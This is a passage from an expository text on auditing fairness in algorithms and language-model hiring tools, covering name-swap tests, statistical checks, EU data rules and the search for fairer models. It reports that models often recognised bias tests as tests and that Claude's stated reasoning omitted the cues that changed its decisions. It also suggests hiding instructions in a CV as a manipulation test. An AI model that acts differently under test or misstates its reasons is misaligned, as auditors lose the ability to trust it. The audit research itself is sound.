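The result depends on the equations, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying them is a strong assumption. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that an auditor must choose which imaginary worlds to consider and decide how close each is to the real one. Suppose a woman applies for a job after five years at home with her children. If she had been a man, she might not have taken the break or chosen the same career. An auditor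 who keeps the break and the career fixed is comparing her with a man who has lived a woman's life, but if the auditor lets them change, it is hard to say in what sense he is the same person as her.

One reply is that discrimination depends on what the decision-maker perceives. An employer can read the same application under the name "Emily" or "Greg", and no one needs to know who Emily would have been as a man. Kline and colleagues describe their experiment as a manipulation of employers' perceptions, and Morla and colleagues say that swapping names is not a counterfactual in Kusner's sense. This is a good defence of paired tests but not of counterfactual fairness. A defender of that criterion can answer that a causal model at least requires auditors to write down their assumptions, so others can dispute them. Kusner and colleagues also allow for versions of the criterion that treat some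 effects of a characteristic as legitimate, though someone must then decide which ones.

Counterfactual fairness may also differ little from demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Predictions that depend only on factors unaffected by group membership will normally meet that requirement. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes this criticism. Kusner and colleagues accept that, on their view, a perfectly accurate prediction of loan default would be unfair if members of one group default more often because prejudiced employers keep them out of work.

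### Putting the question to a language model

Auditors can run a paired test on a language model thousands of times without wasting any recruiter's time. They usually write a template with blanks for a person's characteristics, fill in the blanks in different ways and compare the model's answers.

An early example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions ranging from mortgages and job offers to going on a date. Yes was always the better answer for the person concerned. They repeated each question for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts. Another version used a name to imply race and gender instead of stating them.

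For each prompt, Tamkin and colleagues recorded p, the probability that the model would answer yes, and converted it to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is roughly its average log-odds minus the average for a 60-year-old white man. If the probability of a yes is 50% for him, a score of +1 puts it at 73% for the group. If it is 95% for him, the same score puts it at only 98%. An auditor therefore needs the starting probability to know how many decisions would change.

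Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it was less favourable to people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when the prompt gave only a name instead of stating the person's race. Adding instructions to the prompt, such as telling the model that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on their names (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*). The researchers took the opening messages of real chats, generated replies under different user names, and had another language model judge whether the differences reinforced a harmful stereotype. Replies vary even when the name stays the same, so they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, such as advising John to be a nurse and Mary to be a doctor. They found no significant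 differences in quality, and harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies. The rate was higher for open-ended requests, exceeding 2% when the older GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories. The figures for race are less certain because the judging model agreed less closely with human raters about race than about gender.

Both companies were testing their own products, and developers have since replaced the models several times over.

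### Which groups do the models favour?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted Kline and colleagues' experiment for 14 language models. They used about 6,000 real job advertisements to build 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. They asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview, and looked for a preference in the pairs where the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and an imbalance this large would almost never arise by chance.

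The table shows four of the models.

| | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points, favouring white names | 1.92 points, favouring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.80 points, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points, favouring Black names | 2.12 points, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. The largest race gap among them was 3.01 points in favour of Black names, from a small model in Meta's Llama family. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models first reversed the old bias and then moved some models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test any training methods, and they included only one model from the older generation. A gap in either direction could lead to claims of disparate treatment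 against an American employer, since white applicants and men can also bring them.

Realistic detail can make the gaps much larger. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, instructed models not to discriminate, which worked in simple prompts. They then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

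An employer checking the models' explanations for discrimination would not have found the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed, and its stated reasoning never mentioned either. Editing the models' internal representations reduced the bias more than instructions did. For each open model, Karvonen and Marks found the direction in its internal activity that distinguished Black from white names, or women from men, and moved every applicant to the midpoint of that direction. This kept gaps below 2.5 points, but it requires access that most employers and outside auditors don't have.

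A test of newer models found very little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, invented applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the name. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of 36 comparisons between groups. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. The models also approved 56% of loan applications, with no detectable gap between groups. They rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after the correction.

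These results do not prove that the models are unbiased. When the models ranked loan applicants side by side, the test was not sensitive enough to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research on charitable aid. The hiring test was more precise and did rule out a penalty of that size.

Salary estimates may differ even when invitations do not. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history, education and skills but different signals of gender and race. Five models, most of them older, estimated salaries between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male versions. Acting as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher for men on average.

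Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions used descriptions such as "technical" and the female versions used ones such as "understanding". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior human resources expert. An employer might defend estimates that depend on how applicants describe themselves, but could not defend estimates that depend on a gendered name, title or pronouns.

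Most of this evidence concerns American names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes the Indian research as thin and mixed. In one study, models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often. Another study changed the names in interview transcripts to vary the gender, caste and region they suggested, and found no significant effect.

### How the test can create the result

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the tests themselves. In OpenAI's study, Eloundou and colleagues tested a request for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's choice between the two meanings varied with the user's name. The difference disappeared when they changed "5" to "some".

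A model asked to choose between two applicants may favour whichever one comes first. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the benefit of being listed first was at least as large as any effect of race or gender they measured. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that tests that forced models to pick a winner produced a false selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. A model that always chose the first CV would produce that ratio if the auditor listed one group first in 72% of comparisons. Auditors can avoid this by listing each group first equally often and allowing ties.

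Allowing ties creates another difficulty. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that differed only in the name, the models tied them every time, as they did when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison by mixing stronger and weaker applications, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality and in each position in the list. Only 2% of the models' open-ended answers then described the request as a fairness test.

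They also added disparities to some rankings to see whether their method would detect them. It reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest. Without such a check, an auditor who finds no disparity can't tell whether the model is unbiased or the test is too insensitive to detect bias.

Random variation can look like bias too. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is, on average, 2.25 times the gap between two, so six groups tend to show a wider spread than two runs of the same prompt even if the groups are treated identically. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues made this comparison, found a ratio of about 2.4, and took it as evidence of substantial disparity. They corrected the error by comparing six groups with six repeated runs.

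An auditor's conclusions can also depend on how the test indicates a person's group, as Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. Keita and colleagues cite research in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who used African American English, an effect that a test based on names would miss. Race can also affect a model's decisions when names are removed. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni network from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory.

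A result for one prompt may not apply to the next one the employer writes, so an auditor should test a hiring tool with the employer's own instructions, job descriptions and output format, and vary them to see whether the result changes.

### Agents, and people who take advice

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *AgentFairBench* tests models on hiring, lending and medical triage under conditions meant to imitate increasing independence. In one condition, the model could ask for more information before deciding, but no one supplied it. Each test was a single request to a model, and no action followed, so the results are better evidence about individual decisions than about agents' behavior. In the hiring tests where group made a detectable difference, white men's names scored lowest, but the effect was less than a third of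 the normal variation between repeated requests. An agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and schedules interviews has more opportunities to treat people differently, and an auditor would need to check each of those steps.

People who receive a model's advice can also change its effects. Vecchione and colleagues cite research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which judges followed the recommendations of risk assessment tools inconsistently. Even if a tool passes a paired test, judges could follow its advice more readily for one group than another. To check for this in hiring, an auditor could randomly vary both the name on an application and whether the recruiter sees the model's advice. If the gap between groups is larger when recruiters see the advice, the advice is making discrimination worse.

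Auditors and companies may disagree about which conditions count as normal use. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. Amazon objected that the test had not used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety. The ACLU replied that it had used the software's default threshold of 80%. That choice seems reasonable, since many customers never change the defaults.

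### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

A paired test works only when both people should get the same answer, which is not always the case. Suppose a shop forbids staff to wear anything on their heads and asks a model whether it must make exceptions for job applicants. It may refuse an exception for a baseball cap, but American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a hijab is different. An answer that neither needs an accommodation would be legally wrong even though it treats the applicants alike.

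Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness". They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. If A is the number of questions on which a model correctly distinguishes the groups, the two measures are

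Difference awareness = A ÷ (all questions that call for a distinction)

Contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + questions on which the model wrongly makes a distinction between equals)

Suppose a model gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and makes an unnecessary distinction in 200 of the others. Its difference awareness is 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would score zero on difference awareness.

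Two of the ten models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests, including Anthropic's. They seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures, on which guessing would score 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually reduced their difference awareness, even on factual questions. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair.

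Some of the questions have disputed answers. Four of the eight question sets concern facts or law, and the other four depend on values. One of these covers whether there should be a greater effort to bring Black or white Americans into a particular occupation, and an opponent of affirmative action would reject the answer that counts as correct. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and generally not to average results across them. The factual and legal questions are the safest for an auditor, though the legal set reflects American law at the end of 2024.

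*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may recognise the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Prompting ten models to identify which differences mattered before deciding improved their results on four sets of tests. If this explanation is right, companies can fix some of these failures without retraining.

A hiring assistant that refused every applicant's request to take a written exam in another format would pass a paired test, even though a blind applicant would be unable to take the exam. Auditors should therefore include some cases that call for different treatment, such as a blind applicant who makes this request.

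## How much can an audit's numbers prove?

An auditor can choose a suitable criterion and sensible test cases and still reach the wrong verdict, because the figures cover a limited number of people and the records about them may be wrong. More data solves some of these problems but not others, and it can make a misleading result look more certain.

### Could chance explain the gap?

Suppose a tool invites 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule, but a slightly different set of applicants could have changed it. The usual check is the two-proportion z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to the pymetrics records. It divides the gap by the variation that chance would typically produce:

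z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. Since p is 0.44, the denominator is √(0.44 × 0.56 × 0.02), or about 0.070. That makes z 0.12 ÷ 0.070, or about 1.7. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 5% of samples.

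| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 38% | 100 | 0.76 | 1.7 | Fails | Passes |
| 50% and 38% | 1,000 | 0.76 | 5.4 | Fails | Fails |
| 50% and 42% | 1,000 | 0.84 | 3.6 | Passes | Fails |

The pass in the first row is weak evidence of fairness. If the true rates are 50% and 38%, an auditor with 100 people of each sex will get a significant result only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 270 people of each sex. A small employer can therefore pass year after year with a tool that would fail an audit at a large employer.

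A confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail result because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data. With 100 people per group, the 95% interval runs from 2 percentage points in women's favour to 26 in men's, so either group could be doing better. With 1,000 per group, it runs from 8 to 16 points in men's favour, which leaves little doubt that men do better.

The formula also treats every application as independent. If 1,000 applications come from 250 people who each applied four times, and the tool reuses each person's test results as pymetrics did, the sample provides much less evidence than 1,000 independent applications would.

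### Many comparisons and small groups

A full audit under New York's law contains 23 impact ratios. An auditor who runs many tests should expect some false alarms. If a tool has no real gaps, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one significant result.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests. Bommasani and colleagues used a less severe one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false findings to at most 5% of all findings on average. The auditor ranks the m results from the smallest p-value (the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large) to the largest, finds the last one in the list that satisfies

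p-value ≤ (rank ÷ m) × 0.05

and counts it and everything above it as findings. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three, and Bonferroni keeps one.

The correction changed the pymetrics results considerably. Before it, 17.6% of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and afterwards 10.6% did. For Hispanic applicants the figure fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, because the evidence in nearly all the apparent cases was too weak to pass the corrected test. They add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in enforcement, because a regulator can investigate one employer at a time.

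Companies can also abuse corrections. Under Bonferroni's method, a company could make a gap in the comparison that matters harder to detect by adding a dozen that nobody worries about. The auditor should list the comparisons before seeing any results. Anyone who runs several tests and reports only the favourable ones can also make a tool look fairer than it is.

Auditing intersectional groups, which combine characteristics such as race and sex, requires many comparisons between groups with few members, but leaving them out can hide a large disparity. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool invites 30% of Black women, 50% of Black men, 50% of white women and 30% of white men. It then invites 40% of women, of men, of Black applicants and of white applicants, so separate audits for sex and race would both show parity.

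An audit that includes these groups may still have too few people in them to be conclusive. If a tool invites 150 of 300 white men and 14 of 40 Black women, the impact ratio is 0.70, but z is only 1.8. Adding age or disability would shrink the groups to a few people. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and New York lets auditors leave out groups below 2% of the data. These limits keep out unreliable ratios, but they leave the smallest groups unaudited. Combining several years of records can help if the tool and the jobs have stayed the same. A paired test can also help, because the auditor can write as many applications from Black women as the test requires, but it detects only direct discrimination.

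### A threshold that works in one city can fail in another

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how using the same threshold everywhere can lead auditors to fail a fair system in one city and pass an unfair one in another. The paper covers decisions such as credit and insurance, where outcomes vary between neighbourhoods and a person's address can reveal their race or class. Regulators like a single threshold because it is simple and treats every company alike.

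Their measure compares pairs of people with similar qualifications. A pair counts against the system if the person whose neighbourhood has more members of the protected group gets the bad outcome and the other person does not. The score is

T = Σ(w × |π₁ − π₂| × Δ) ÷ Σw

where w is larger for pairs who are more alike, π₁ and π₂ are the protected group's shares of the two neighbourhoods, and Δ is 1 if the pair counts against the system and 0 otherwise.

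Even a fair system scores above zero. If two people each have a 20% chance of rejection, there is a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) that the system will reject the one from the neighbourhood with more protected residents and accept the other. A fair system's exact score depends on who lives where. Outcomes may also cluster for legitimate reasons, such as local job markets, and these clusters may happen to overlap with the areas where the protected group lives.

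Nobody knows for certain whether a real system is fair, so Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 residents and made the decisions fair in some and unfair in others. They set a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of fair cities without clustering, then applied it to fair cities with clustering. It flagged 9.2% of them, or 21.0% if the auditor knew each neighbourhood's true make-up and residents' true qualifications. When the auditor instead calculated what a fair system would score in each city, the figures fell to 3.4% and 6.2% respectively.

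| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Verdict with a borrowed threshold of 0.0441 | Unfair | Fair |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with the city's own threshold | Fair | Unfair |

Larger samples did not fix the borrowed threshold, because they make the measurement of each city more precise but do not reduce the differences between cities. With samples of 1,600 residents, the threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair cities when the auditor knew the true make-up of the neighbourhoods.

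Giving each city its own threshold requires a value judgment about how much a fair system may vary between neighbourhoods. Location is a legitimate factor in the price of flood insurance, but lowering someone's credit score because they live in a poor area penalises them for their neighbours. An auditor who allowed no legitimate variation flagged 15.9% of fair cities as unfair. Allowing very fine local variation explained away real discrimination, and the share of unfair cities detected fell from 46.6% to 14.6%. Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to make this choice before anyone examines the outcomes, since a later choice "could be tuned to produce any desired verdict".

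These error rates come from artificial cities and one unusual measure, so they will not carry over to other audits. The advice to standardise the procedure and let the threshold vary still seems sound for any measure on which a fair system's score would differ from place to place. An impact ratio is not such a measure, because its target is 1 everywhere. In the simulations, an audit with realistic data and its own threshold detected only 22.4% of the unfair cities, so passing it was weak evidence of fairness.

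### When the records measure the wrong thing

The best-known example of a flawed outcome measure comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care, which its designers treated as a stand-in for need. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care.

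As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An invented example shows why error rates would not reveal this. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 200 in each group need extra help. All 200 in group A have high spending, but only 100 in group B do, because the others struggle to see a doctor. The tool predicts spending perfectly and selects everyone with high spending.

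| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need help | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with high spending, all selected | 200 | 100 |
| True positive rate, judged by spending | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, judged by spending | 0% | 0% |
| Precision, judged by spending | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, judged by need | 100% | 50% |

The tool passes audits for equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though it misses half of the people in group B who need help. These metrics, like calibration, rely on spending records for the true outcome, so errors in the records also distort the audit results. Sampling a million patients would make those results more precise but would not correct them.

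An audit for demographic parity would show that the tool selects 20% of group A and 10% of group B. But the company could cite the same spending records to argue that the base rates are also 20% and 10%. To refute this, the auditor needs a second measure of the outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the scores with patients' medical conditions. An auditor of a hiring tool might compare its scores with sales figures or length of service as well as managers' ratings, though a second measure can have the same faults as the first.

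Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the health-care algorithm's developer to make it predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the disparity by 84%. Adjusting cut-offs to equalise error rates on spending would not have achieved this, because the problem was the choice of spending as the thing to predict.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Auditors often lack data on race or ethnicity, as they did in New York. Bommasani and colleagues analysed only the pymetrics applicants who had reported their race. They expect that they undercounted adverse impact, partly because positions with too few such applicants dropped out of the analysis.

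The alternative is to estimate race, which American lenders commonly do from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the two by multiplication. Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, ignoring other groups. The applicant's district is home to one in 10,000 of the country's white people and six in 10,000 of its Black people. The relative weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4 ÷ 3.0, or 80%.

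Errors in these estimates can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.76. The auditor labels each applicant with their more likely race, and one in five people in each labelled group is mislabelled. The selection rate is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 38%, or 47.6%, for people labelled white and 40.4% for those labelled Black. The ratio rises to 0.85, and the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

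That calculation assumes the mistakes are random, which is unlikely. The method tends to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white areas. If those people are also better off and more likely to get a loan, the people it correctly labels Black will be poorer than Black applicants in general, and the audit may exaggerate the gap. An auditor should check the estimates against a sample of people who reported their own race, and test whether the errors are related to the tool's decisions.

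Estimated data also make unfairness harder to detect. In Jafta and colleagues' simulations, audits that used the true make-up of each neighbourhood detected 43.8% of the unfair cities, about twice the rate for audits that estimated it from individual records.

### What European law now allows

Asking people directly would be more accurate, but European privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Discrimination law also forbids unequal treatment based on these characteristics, so a privacy rule meant to protect people can prevent an auditor from finding out that a system harms them. Sex and age are not special categories, so they are easier to audit.

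The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends it in a new Article 4a to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. An employer that buys a hiring tool can now use ethnicity data to test how the tool treats its own applicants. The organisation must find the data strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and must meet six conditions:

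- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and they must keep the data confidential.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
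- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The safeguards are needed because a list of applicants' religions or illnesses could do great harm if misused. The EU's data protection authorities commented on the proposal in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

But the fourth condition makes independent auditing harder, because a company can test its own system with ethnicity data that a researcher or journalist is not allowed to see. Article 4a does not specify whether an auditor the company hires counts as another party. An organisation can avoid this problem by running the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for the journalists, but the auditor then has to trust it to run them honestly. Once the data are deleted, a later auditor also cannot repeat the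 calculations. Companies could keep anonymous totals for each group so that someone could at least check the arithmetic.

The new rule, Article 4a, permits testing but does not require it of deployers or of providers of systems that are not high-risk. It also does not require applicants to disclose anything. A company can therefore still avoid learning its ethnic selection rates by not collecting the data.

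### What access an auditor needs

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning the auditor can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs, but not how the system works. This access reveals little about a company's technology, lets the auditor test a system before anyone uses it, and still works after the developer retrains the model. It also makes the source of the evidence clear, because the outputs come from the system itself.

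Goyal and colleagues similarly found that extra queries helped auditors more than access to a model's internals. But Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. It also cannot supply facts about real applicants. An auditor who writes the applications decides how qualified they are, so the selection rates describe the test cases, not the people who apply.

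The access an auditor needs therefore depends on what they want to find out.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does changing a name change the decision? | Permission to submit queries |
| Do selection rates differ between groups? | Real decisions and people's group membership |
| Do error rates differ between groups? | The same, plus a reliable record of outcomes |
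| Why does a gap exist? | The model's inputs, the cut-offs and the records of each stage |
| Could another model do better? | Data for training and testing alternatives |

Companies have some good reasons to resist the later requests, such as applicants' privacy. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold decisions and group membership, because a table of who was selected reveals almost nothing about how a model works. European law already requires more openness from very large online platforms. Cen and Alur note that the Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of these platforms and gives researchers special access to data.

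### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Under American law, a less discriminatory alternative can decide a disparate-impact case, so both sides may need to know whether a fairer model exists. One often does, which *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) attributes to "model multiplicity", meaning that many models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each are qualified. One model wrongly rejects 20 qualified women and wrongly selects 20 unqualified men, so it selects 30 women and 70 men. Another wrongly rejects ten qualified applicants of each sex and wrongly selects ten unqualified ones, so it selects 50 women and 50 men. Both models are 80% accurate, but their impact ratios are 0.43 and 1.00.

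In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that finding the better model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They argue that this is unlikely to be a serious obstacle in practice, because a company needs to find only a fairer model, not the fairest possible one. In their experiments, randomly generating alternatives sometimes reduced the disparity on new data without reducing performance. The difficulty of the search is therefore a poor reason for a company not to try.

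How long a company should search is less clear. Retraining the same model with a different random starting point gives slightly different decisions, so someone can always ask for one more attempt. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. If training another model costs c and the company values each unit of reduction in the gap at b, it may stop when

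expected reduction from one more model ≤ c ÷ b

For example, if each model costs $500 and the company values narrowing the gap by one percentage point at $10,000, it can stop when it expects another model to narrow the gap by less than 0.05 points. The company cannot know the expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. The company could show this limit to a court as evidence that it searched reasonably.

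On public credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that the gains from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases were extremely small after fewer than ten. This undermines the complaint that the search for a fairer model never ends. But the result applies only to repeated training with one procedure. A company that stops after 60 attempts may still find a much fairer model by collecting better data or choosing a different outcome to predict, as the health-care case showed.

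The rule also lets the company choose b, so a company that places little value on fairness can stop almost at once. The law gives little guidance on this choice. Hays and colleagues point out that in 2020 the US housing department said companies need not accept "materially greater costs" for an alternative, but in 2023 it said some extra cost would not rule one out.

Picking the best of many models raises the multiple comparisons problem again. Suppose 60 models all have the same true gap, and the auditor's measurements are independent and typically off by one percentage point. The model with the smallest measured gap will look about 2.3 points better than it is. The company should therefore measure the chosen model again on data it didn't use to choose it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise treats the existence of an alternative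 as something to test statistically, because regulators have limited data.

Fresh data are hard to find in a lawsuit, where both sides may already have seen all the records. Laufer and colleagues illustrate the danger with a rule that selects exactly the qualified people in the company's development data and accepts everyone who applied later. The rule has perfect accuracy on the development data and no disparity among the later applicants, yet no employer could use it. Measuring accuracy on the later applicants would not solve the problem, because a lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts must also ask whether a proposed alternative is reasonable, for instance whether it is much more complicated than the original model. Complexity matters because simpler models are more likely to work on new people.

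Applicants find it harder than companies to show that a fairer model is possible, because they rarely have the model, the data or the computing power to build one. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show that a fairer model exists without building it. The applicant's expert trains small models with different balances between accuracy and equal selection rates, and plots the best combinations. The expert then uses a formula with seven constants to predict the best combinations for a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model is much worse than predicted, a fairer alternative was probably feasible. The expert would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data its developer used.

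In principle, seven small models are enough to fit seven constants, but the experiments used many more, with 100 settings and three runs of each. All the data were synthetic. Cen and colleagues also found that several different curves fitted the same results well, so two experts could make different predictions about the employer's model. The researchers do not know whether a court would accept such a prediction as proof, but suggest that it could at least support an applicant's request to see the model and its data.

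## Does a passed fairness audit show that a system serves society's values?

A hiring tool could pass a fairness audit, with equal error rates for women and men and no fairer model found after a long search, and still leak applicants' medical details, reject people without giving a reason and offer no way to appeal. The audit would miss these problems because it compares groups. Some audit frameworks therefore cover other values too, but those values can be harder to test, and some conflict with fairness.

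### From values to evidence

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, drew eleven values from ethics documents by governments, companies and campaign groups. They arranged the values in a circle, an arrangement borrowed from a psychological theory of human values. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Privacy, security and performance lie opposite transparency and explainability. Fairness, non-discrimination and respect for the public interest lie opposite contestability, human control and human agency.

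Each value has several criteria, and the evidence for each criterion may be a number, a working practice or a document. The table lists one criterion for each of six values and adds an example of how an auditor might check it in a hiring tool.

| Value | Criterion | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Predictions are correct | Compare scores with later job performance |
| Privacy | People can have their data erased | Send a deletion request and see what remains |
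| Autonomy | People can opt out of an automated decision | See whether a person assesses those who opt out |
| Explanation | People can understand the decision | Ask rejected applicants what counted against them |
| Redress | People can argue against the decision | Count the appeals and the decisions they changed |
| Safety | The system resists manipulation | Hide instructions in a CV and see if its score rises |

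Yurrita and colleagues do not set pass marks, but they point out that a system with equal error rates may still be unfair if the rates are too high. For example, a tool that wrongly rejects 60% of qualified people in every group satisfies equal opportunity, but few applicants would call it fair.

Yurrita and colleagues illustrate a conflict between explanation and privacy with an imaginary life insurer whose model accepts or refuses applicants partly on their medical history. Some methods explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which could reveal those people's medical details. The researchers want developers, auditors, doctors, insurance experts and applicants to negotiate how much explanation to give up for privacy. Their framework helps these groups find and discuss the conflict, but has no rule for settling it. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge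 that they have not yet tested whether it works consistently in different settings.

Fairness and human control can conflict too. Letting staff overrule a system protects people from its mistakes, but in the Dutch student grant checks, most of the disparity arose when staff themselves chose which students to check.

### A conflict between privacy and fairness

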